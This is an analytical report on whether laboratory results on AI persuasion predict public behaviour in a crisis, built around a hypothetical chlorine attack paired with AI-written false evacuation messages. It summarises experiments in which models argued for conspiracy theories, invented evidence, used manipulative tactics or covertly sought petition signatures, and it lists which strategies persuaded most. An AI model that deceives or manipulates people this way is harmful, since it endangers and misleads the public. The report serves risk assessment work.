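# Extrapolating laboratory AI persuasion results to public behaviour in a crisis

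## What a damage multiplier is and how persuasion could enter it

Conversational AI systems, such as chatbots, can write messages or talk with people. In controlled experiments, they shift people's opinions and move some of them to small actions, such as giving money. An attacker could use that ability in an emergency by sending persuasive messages alongside a physical or cyber attack, so that the public's reaction adds to the damage. A damage multiplier is the total harm from an attack accompanied by AI-made messages, divided by the harm the same attack would do without them. Its size has some practical importance because AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out which model abilities call for extra precautions, have to address how much harm persuasion could add.

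Suppose saboteurs break open a chlorine tank at a plant on the edge of a city. Officials evacuate the streets beside the plant and ask everyone else to go indoors, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. Within minutes, people across the city receive a flood of messages that an AI system has tailored to each district. The messages claim that the gas is seeping into houses and that the only safe option is to drive away now.

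For most of these residents the official advice is sound. Stewart-Evans (2020), in *Chemical Hazards and Poisons Report*, a review for Public Health England, explains that outdoor gas enters a building slowly, so the concentration inside stays lower while the cloud passes, although the protection wears off with time. Resources' *Responding to chemical accidents by sheltering in place* gives one expert's estimate that sheltering cuts the dose to about a tenth if the release lasts ten minutes and the air in the house changes once an hour. People who leave may travel through the densest part of the cloud. When a plastics factory in south-west England caught fire in 1999, the emergency services evacuated 472 residents, then changed their minds and advised the other 1,278 to stay in. In a survey by Kinra, Lewendon and colleagues (2005), reported in *Evacuation decisions in a chemical air pollution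 incident*, 19.7% of evacuated respondents had four or more symptoms, compared with 9.5% of those who sheltered.

Parts of the scenario have already happened. Южный федеральный's *Волгоградцев пытаются запугать фейком об аварии на заводе* (2026), a news report from southern Russia, describes notices that people in the Volgograd region received in November 2026. They looked like alerts from the emergencies ministry and falsely reported trouble at a chemical plant. The ministry blamed a hack of its information systems, and the report does not mention AI. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) does report AI-made warnings of invented storms in viral videos. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours now spread faster than emergency managers can respond and slow disaster relief.

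### The multiplier and two ratios that resemble it

The damage multiplier is M = H₁ / H₀, where H₁ is the harm from the chlorine leak together with the AI-made messages and H₀ is the harm from the leak alone. M is 1 if the messages made no difference to the harm and 1.2 if they increased it by a fifth. The same messages might add many injuries but hardly any deaths, so M means little without a stated measure of harm.

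H₀ is easy to get wrong because it includes the harm that occurs when some people don't follow official instructions. In January 2005 a freight train crashed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and released a cloud of chlorine that killed nine people. Officials first told residents to shelter and later ordered everyone within a mile to leave. *Evacuation Behavior in Response to the Graniteville, South Carolina, Chlorine Spill* (Mitchell, Edmonds and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of households between one and two miles out, where no evacuation order applied. It found that 59% of respondents had left anyway. More than half in that zone believed they had received a message to evacuate, and many did not know how far they lived from the crash. *Improving Shadow Evacuation Management* (Mitchell, Cutter and Edmonds, 2007) calls this over-response a shadow evacuation and suggests that more geographic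 detail in the warnings might have limited it.

All of that happened without any hostile message. The proportions were quite different after a 2019 ammonia leak in Lake County, Illinois, where 33 of 48 surveyed residents stayed in until officials lifted the shelter order (Rispens, Jones and colleagues, 2020, *Anhydrous Ammonia Chemical Release*). Neither survey is strong, because the Illinois one covered only 23 homes and only about a fifth of the households approached in Graniteville gave usable answers. Still, they suggest that the baseline, meaning what people would have done without the AI-made messages, could be anything from under a third of residents leaving to well over half. An observer therefore cannot work out M just by watching cars leave the city. Stewart-Evans reports a similar difficulty in earlier work on evacuation risk, which could not separate people who left because of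 the accident from people who left because of the advice.

M can be less than 1. A message that repeats correct advice to shelter in plainer words could keep people indoors who would otherwise have driven away, and *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) suggests that chatbots could improve disaster communication if people take them seriously. A hostile message can also reduce harm by accident. Stewart-Evans recounts that responders in Graniteville came to regard evacuation as the best option, even though people would have to leave through the gas, and that the delay in advising it left many sheltering residents ill. Someone who had followed a false early order to leave might have fared better. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts the choice between shelter and evacuation among the most consequential in a chemical incident, and whether a "leave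 now" message harms or helps depends on whether officials chose correctly.

Total harm divided by physical harm is often mistaken for a damage multiplier, and it is a much larger number. *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2010), which models a dirty bomb in Los Angeles, separates the resource loss from an attack (deaths, destruction, closed businesses) from the behavioural effect, which comes from fear and changed perceptions of risk. It cites an estimate that fear of flying after September 2001 cost around $100 billion, more than 80% of the economic losses that the same researchers attributed to the attacks on the World Trade Center. On that estimate, the total loss was more than five times the remainder. *Public Response* (Burns, 2009), a set of slides on scenarios that included a terrorist release of chlorine, gives a preliminary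 155% increase from indirect effects such as stigma and higher wage demands. If that is an increase over the direct effects, the ratio is about 2.55. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, and the fear of flying in 2001 arose without it. Using "five times" as an estimate of how much AI persuasion could multiply the harm from an attack would attribute the entire public reaction to the AI's messages.

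The other ratio is the harm with AI-made messages divided by the harm with human-made ones. It isolates what AI adds for an attacker who would have run a disinformation campaign anyway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models persuaded better than paid human persuaders and political consultants, so this ratio may exceed 1. It can also be close to 1 while M is large, if human-written messages would have done nearly as much harm.

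Invented figures for a single attack show how far apart the three can lie. Say the gas would injure 100 people if the public reaction added nothing, 150 with the ordinary reaction, 160 with human-made false messages and 165 with AI-made ones. Then M is 165/150, or 1.10. Total harm over physical harm is 1.65, and AI over human is about 1.03. Simple identities connect them:

total / physical = M × (H₀ / physical harm)

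M = (AI-made / human-made) × (harm with human-made messages / H₀)

### Where the idea of amplification comes from

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) is a standard source in risk research for the idea that a reaction can outgrow the event that caused it. It examines why events that experts rate as minor sometimes set off enormous public responses. Its main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the utility that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

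In their framework, amplification happens while information travels and again when society responds to it. Information passes through "stations", such as news media, public agencies, scientists and circles of friends, and each one strengthens some signals, drops others and sends on a new version. Kasperson and colleagues identified four properties of information that may amplify a risk: its volume, how disputed it is, how dramatic it is, and the associations its words carry. High volume may amplify a risk whether or not the content is accurate, and repetition by apparently different sources tends to make a claim more believable. AI-made messages could most obviously enter here, because a system that can write thousands of distinct texts under different names can easily supply both volume and apparent corroboration. This is an inference from the framework, which dates from an age of newspapers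 and telephones.

People then interpret what they have heard, using mental shortcuts, the views of their group and their sense of what the event says about future risk. A train wreck with many dead may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a small mishap in a reactor makes them expect worse accidents. The resulting behaviour has further consequences, which can spread well beyond those first affected. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by over 25%. Responses to an event can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of running one. Residents who flee a chlorine leak by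 driving into the cloud also add to the physical harm.

The framework also covers attenuation, in which the public underrates a danger. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all of which are well-documented dangers. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still described amplification and attenuation together.

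The 1988 paper supplies no number for M. It describes its framework as "fledgling" and leaves open whether a full theory could ever predict particular public responses. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, provides some empirical support. It concludes that amplification substantially affects the size of social and economic impacts and varies systematically with the kind of risk. Kasperson and colleagues also denied that there is any "true" risk underneath a socially distorted one. This is an objection to dividing total harm by physical harm, but it does not apply to M, because both H₁ and H₀ include public reaction.

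### The chain from message to harm

To estimate M, one has to follow a message from the sender to the damage. A workable chain is:

extra actions = people at risk × reach × change in action per person reached × social multiplier

extra harm = extra actions × average harm per extra action

M = 1 + extra harm / H₀

Reach is the share of the population that receives and pays attention to a message within the relevant period; a text that someone opens after the cloud has gone does not count. The change in action is how much the message increases a person's chance of leaving. The social multiplier is the total change in the group's behaviour divided by the change the message would cause if people did not react to one another. If every ten drivers the message persuades lead five neighbours to follow, the multiplier is 1.5. Harm per extra action can be negative, in which case M falls below 1.

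Suppose a city of 100,000 people is under advice to stay indoors. Messages reach 20% of them and raise the chance of leaving by three percentage points among those they reach, and the social multiplier is 1.5. The result is 100,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 × 1.5 = 900 extra departures. If the symptom rates from the English factory fire are taken at face value, 19.7% of people who leave and 9.5% of people who stay have four or more symptoms, so the 900 departures add about 92 people with that many symptoms. If 30% of the city would have left anyway, H₀ is about 12,560 such people, and M is roughly 1.007. Apart from the symptom rates, these inputs are made up, but with real inputs too, each link after the first is a fraction or a modest factor, and the added harm is compared with a baseline that is already large.

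The product is a first approximation, and it fails when the links depend on one another. Suppose the city has two districts of 50,000 people. The messages reach 30% of the first district and raise departures among those people by five percentage points. In the second, they reach 10% and raise departures by one point. The plain averages are still 20% and three points, which gives 600 departures before the social multiplier. The true figure is 800, so the product is too low, because the messages reach the most people where they are also most persuasive. If they mainly reached people who were already going to leave, the product would be too high.

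Congestion is a worse problem. On an empty road, 900 more people in cars would not hold up anyone else, but on a road near capacity they could bring 30,000 others to a halt inside the cloud. If each of those 30,000 faced one extra percentage point of risk, there would be 300 more cases, over three times the harm from the 900 themselves. Mitchell and colleagues raised this concern about Graniteville, where unnecessary traffic could have trapped people in real danger. The effects of information may be similarly uneven, as Jagiello and Hills (2018) point to studies suggesting that its spread through a population can amplify nonlinearly and rapidly change attitudes and behaviour. If so, a social multiplier from a small group would be wrong for a city.

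### How an experiment measures the change in action

Laboratory work on AI persuasion bears most directly on one link in the chain, the change in action per person reached. The factory fire shows why measuring such a change takes an experiment. The gap between 19.7% and 9.5% is 10.2 percentage points. In relative terms the first figure is about double the second, but the chain needs percentage points because it multiplies them by numbers of people. However, people were not randomly assigned to evacuate or shelter. Kinra and colleagues estimated that the evacuees had been exposed to less smoke in the first six hours than those who sheltered, so smoke before the move is a poor explanation for the evacuees' extra symptoms. The stress of the evacuation might account for some of them, but the survey could not separate it from the effects of smoke.

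Random assignment deals with initial differences between groups by letting chance decide which participants get the persuasive message. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in age, health, nervousness and everything else, measured or not, so a later gap too big to be due to chance must come from the message. The average gap is the treatment effect. If 15% of the people who got the message sign a petition and 12% of the others do, the treatment effect is three percentage points.

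The measured effect of persuasion depends on what the control group received. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a question in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for at least five exchanges with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group turned over cards with written information that was also one-sided. Everyone then gave a final view and faced two tests of behaviour, a commitment in principle and one involving money. The difference between the groups therefore measures what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading. That is closer to comparing AI-made with human-made messages than to M, whose denominator includes no persuasive message.

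## What AI persuasion experiments measure

Many experiments on AI persuasion have a control group that receives no persuasive message, so they come closer to the comparison in M than the Google DeepMind studies did. Most of them measure an attitude outcome, which is an opinion or belief that participants report by moving a slider on a survey scale. Participants don't have to make a practical decision, such as whether to get into a car.

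### How a typical experiment runs

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a fairly standard procedure. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, at about £12 an hour. Each participant first rated a position on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned the participant to either a persuader or a control conversation, in which ChatGPT discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The two sides took turns typing. Participants could stop after two turns, and the software ended the conversation at ten. Conversations with a persuader had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. After the conversation, participants rated the same position again.

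The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the group with a persuader finishes at 58 while the group without one finishes at 46, the effect is 12 points. The control group does not need to have a conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or browsed a blank page. These conditions do not resemble the baseline in an emergency, when people who never see a hostile message still hear sirens, official advice and their neighbours' guesses.

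Researchers who may have misled participants also have to correct the false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for conspiracy theories and, in most of their studies, allowed the models to invent evidence. After the final rating, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI model, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction, though most people's confidence changed much less.

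### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three studies had 76,977 British participants in total, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. The studies covered 707 political positions and 19 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 points.

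Some features that worry people had little effect on persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Using ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumed to be the same size, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points, a larger difference than that. The difference lay in their post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text.

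An attacker without access to the best models could partly compensate by selecting the most persuasive of a weaker model's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would persuade a participant most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older of the two GPT-4o versions.

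The team tried eight instructions, and the instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply being told to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral values, were less effective than that simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

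Automated fact-checking, which agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other instructions but 62% under the instruction to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would raise the average effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

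On this evidence, tailoring messages to each district might add less than the chlorine scenario suggests, although details about local streets and wind could matter in ways that a person's politics does not. Format makes a clearer difference. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. Someone deciding whether to flee a gas cloud would probably read a text rather than hold a nine-minute conversation, so the lower figure is more relevant.

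### AI compared with human persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four studies measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations. The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary survey workers shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research.

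Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI initially produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If the advantage comes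 from volume, an AI system has little chance to use it within a single short text alert, though the sender could still produce a great many messages at once.

A year earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had instead found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. AI could still have had an effect, because it was compared with people who were also trying to persuade. The figure is relevant to the ratio of AI-made to human-made harm but provides very little information about M.

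The estimates behind the pooled average also vary widely, and about 76% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Some studies had GPT-3 write a single short message, while others used whole conversations with later models. One of the seven, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no evidence that talking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Differences in language model, topic and format accounted for most of the variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with so many factors and only 12 estimates may be fitting noise. Their search ended in May 2025, before the experiments with the debaters. A sensible crisis estimate would use a range for the particular format and topic, because the average across all of them does not describe any actual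 attack.

### Settled opinions and uncertain ones

Persuasion results depend a good deal on the topic. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to shift some of people's most settled opinions. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that advocated one of the top two candidates. Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News.

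The shifts were larger than traditional video adverts typically produce, but some were still small in absolute terms. A referee's report on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, puts the American effects at two to three points on a 0–100 scale. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), these controlled conditions make it unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics.

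Costello and colleagues chose beliefs that were open to change. Their 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two was not significant, so the AI was not clearly better at debunking the theories than at promoting them. The study had no separate control group because earlier work had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

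Standard GPT-4o was about as effective. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more effective, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Few residents near a chemical plant have a settled view on how fast chlorine gets into a house, so persuading them of a false claim about the gas may be more like these cases than like changing their choice of president. If so, the larger figures are the better guide to how far beliefs could move, but they do not measure how many people would leave.

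When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief in the conspiracy theory shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. In roughly 15% of those conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. The smaller effect seems at odds with the Llama result, where permission to fabricate did not make the model more persuasive. A likely explanation is that many true facts support most policy positions, while far fewer support a conspiracy theory. Accurate statements could still mislead. In the first study, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points.

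The corrections worked very well. In the first study, they lowered belief by 19.2 points from its peak, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, participants received them within minutes, one to one, from a system that had read the whole conversation. A radio denial has none of those advantages and comes too late for anyone who has already driven into the gas.

Changes in belief carried over only weakly to what people said they would share. In the fourth study, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points after Claude argued for it, 8.5 after Grok did and about 4 after Gemini did, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguments against the theory cut supporting posts by 23.9 percentage points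 and raised opposing ones by 22.2. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because being wrong can hurt their reputation. In an emergency, fewer people might pass on a false warning than believe it. But texting a relative to get out carries much less social risk than defending a conspiracy theory, so the gap between believing and sharing could also be smaller.

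### How long the effects last

Part of the persuasive effect lasts for at least a month. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third remained after more than a month.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% and that the effect lasted at least two months. That result now needs some caution because *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan) describes inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and his co-authors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and approximate size.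 *Science* is evaluating the corrected results.

Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers point out that participants who had only said what the researchers wanted to hear would be unlikely to show any effect months later, so the remaining AI effect is some reassurance that the original changes were real.

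The immediate effect is the relevant measure for a decision that residents make within the hour. How quickly the effect fades matters more for slow harm, such as people avoiding the city's shops and hotels long after the chlorine has gone.

### Why ten points is not ten per cent of people

An average shift of ten points on a 0–100 scale could come from everyone moving ten points, from a quarter of people moving 40 points, or from a tenth moving the full 100, so the average doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In Costello and colleagues' first study, arguments for a conspiracy theory had a slightly larger average effect than arguments against it, yet only 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards the theory, while 16% moved that far away from it.

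How many people change sides also depends on where they start. A 10-point shift takes someone who starts at 45 past the midpoint, but not someone who starts at 20. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Some would have switched without any persuasion, because people often give a slightly different answer the second time. The estimated gap between AI and human persuaders, 16.5 percentage points, is therefore safer to use than the 48%. This gap is much larger than the gaps in average ratings, which ran from 4.1 to 8.2 points.

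Researchers often call one point on the scale a "percentage point", which makes the mistake easier. The chain from message to harm needs percentage points of people who act. To see how far apart the two can be, suppose that residents drive away once their belief that staying is dangerous passes 80 out of 100. Suppose also that their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Then:

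share who leave = 1 − Φ((80 − average belief) / 20)

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A ten-point rise in average belief has very different results depending on the starting point:

| Average belief before and after | Share who leave before and after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 → 40 | 0.6% → 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 50 → 60 | 6.7% → 15.9% | 9.2 |
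| 70 → 80 | 30.9% → 50.0% | 19.1 |

The cut-off and the spread are invented, and the last row is especially rough because the bell curve runs past the ends of the scale. Real residents would also have different cut-offs, and some would stay however frightened they were because they have no car. Still, a published shift of ten points could mean almost no extra departures or a great many.

### What a crisis would change

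External validity is how far a result holds for people, settings and times other than those in the study. The choice of participants may be a smaller problem than the setting. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used a convenience sample, but weighting it to match the British population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results. The setting is harder to adjust for, and it is uncertain whether people would hold conversations as long as those in the study without being paid.

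The experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* took place unusually soon after the event it concerned, while the facts were still coming out. In the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, 789 American adults took part, and those with conspiratorial views about the attempt talked with an AI for five turns. But they were survey participants discussing an attack on someone else, and they had no urgent decision to make. In a chlorine leak, people could be in danger themselves and have to decide quickly what to do.

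| Condition | In the experiments | In a crisis such as the chlorine leak |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Policies, candidates and conspiracy theories, many of them familiar for years | A new local event, with facts that change by the minute |
| Attention | Participants receive payment and typically read and reply for 5 to 14 minutes | Nobody pays residents to read, and sirens, children and phone calls compete with the message |
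| Persuaders | One partner at a time, with nobody else in the conversation to disagree | Officials, journalists, neighbours and strangers repeat or contradict the message |
| Danger | A wrong belief does the participant no physical harm | A wrong belief can lead to injury, whether the resident leaves or stays |
| Deadline | No urgent decision depends on the final rating | Residents may have to choose within minutes, before they can check a claim |

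## From changed opinions to changed actions

Estimating the harm a message could cause requires knowing how many people would act on it, which a rating on a survey scale does not measure. Few AI persuasion experiments have measured behavioural outcomes, which are things participants do, such as signing a petition or giving money. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did, with 14,779 adults in Britain, some of whom took part twice.

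### Persuading people to sign a petition

Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it, then talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model was told to get them to sign without revealing that aim. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. To be counted as signing, participants then had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. Their signatures went to the real petition.

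In the first study, with 8,000 people, the AI conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950, they raised it by 19.7 points. The second study used newer models, some different petitions and instructions designed to produce action. The new instructions can't explain the whole increase, because an instruction used in both studies, to supply facts about the issue, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second.

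The first study also measured actions that required money or effort. Each person received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. The conversations raised the share given by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p per person. Participants could also earn the organisation 3p for each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks, a small effect that was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. At the end, everyone could redirect the money they had raised to a different charity, at no cost to themselves. The conversations made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was.

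Hackenburg and colleagues found a much larger effect on giving in the last of their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, in which 2,888 people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves, increased the average gift by 21.3p compared with a neutral conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by 6.6p. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 to divide and detected no remaining effect from either. AI persuasion moved about a fifth of the bonus in this experiment and about a twentieth in the petition study. This fourfold difference between two good experiments is awkward for forecasters, and it is hard to explain because the petition study covered eight organisations, of which Save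 the Children was only one, and also used other AI models and told them to seek signatures.

### Methods that changed opinions did not get more signatures

If the methods that change opinions most also produce the most action, researchers can use opinion experiments to rank the danger of different models and messages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing their experimental conditions. The first study had 15 conditions, which combined each of five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. For each condition, they measured the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

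Supplying facts showed the clearest mismatch between changing opinions and changing actions. In the first study, the instruction to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way. In the second study, the same instruction changed opinions the most but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly large verbal commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7. The choice of strategy still mattered far less for signing than for opinions, where effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

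Both studies have few conditions for estimating a correlation, fifteen in the first and only eight in the second. If each condition counts as one independent observation, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first study and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. With eight strategies, r would have had to exceed roughly 0.71 to be statistically significant. Chance variation in each condition's estimated effects and the narrow range of the effects on signing also tend to pull r towards zero.

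The 15 conditions were enough to reveal a strong correlation (r = 0.87) between how much participants said they had learned from a conversation and its effect on their support. An equally strong correlation between the effects on support and on signing is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. The comparison was also only between conditions, so within a single condition, the people whose support rose most could still have been the most likely to sign.

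Older evidence points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This evidence is far broader than the two petition experiments, but those experiments varied whole conversations with AI models rather than single messages. The petition results are a good reason to distrust a ranking of AI methods based on opinions alone, but they are too imprecise to show that opinions have no bearing on action.

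Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. A message about the chlorine leak could likewise lead more of the residents who already think they should leave to do so, without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. But there may be less scope for mobilisation in a leak than with a petition. Someone who cares about pigs may never have come across a petition to sign, whereas someone who believes gas is entering the house has an obvious reason to leave without prompting.

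### Belief and behaviour in the Google DeepMind studies

Akbulut and colleagues had 3,603 participants in their public policy studies, 3,309 in finance and 3,189 in health. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements. The table compares participants who read one-sided cards with those who talked to an AI model instructed to use manipulative tactics. The percentages come from the researchers' published counts.

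| Outcome | Public policy, cards → AI | Finance, cards → AI | Health, cards → AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, among those who started opposed | 31% → 49% | 35% → 65% | 46% → 55% |
| Moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, among the rest | 47% → 56% | 17% → 49% | 58% → 59% |
| Commitment in principle | 34% → 40% (signed a petition) | 17% → 20% (asked to see an adviser) | 20% → 21% (asked to see an adviser) |
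| Commitment of money | 12% → 15% (donated) | 52% → 62% (invested a bonus) | 10% → 11% (paid for a trial) |

Five of the six belief measures rose significantly, but of the six behavioural measures, only signing the petition and investing the bonus did. In finance, the share who changed sides rose by 30 percentage points and the share who invested rose by ten. In health, AI persuaded more people to switch supplements but did not make them detectably more willing to pay for one. The cards were unusually persuasive in that domain, and participants found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive there, so the weak results may be poor evidence about health decisions in general.

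Some of the extra petition signatures may come from people who changed sides and would have signed a petition for either view. Participants saw whichever petition matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it favoured the AI's side. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the petition did not depend on the participant's final opinion.

A second group talked to a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive and had no instruction to manipulate. On public policy, this model used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of its replies, compared with 30.3% for the model told to manipulate. Yet 39% of the second group signed, compared with 40% of the first, and the shares who donated were nearly identical. Telling the model to manipulate did affect some beliefs, strengthening more people's existing preferences in finance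 and getting more people to change sides in health, but it made no significant difference to any behaviour in any of the three domains.

Results for individual tactics were equally mixed in the public policy conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. No tactic had a significant association with behaviour. These are correlations within conversations, and a model might turn to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting. Another AI model counted the tactics and agreed with human labels on only 57% of the hard cases, which would make any real association harder to detect. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) found something similar in 1,017 conversations in which one online worker asked another to give part of their pay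 to charity. The persuader's strategy was a poor predictor of donations, and attempts to induce guilt were associated with less giving. An assessor who counts manipulative phrases in a model's output would therefore learn little about how many people it could persuade to act.

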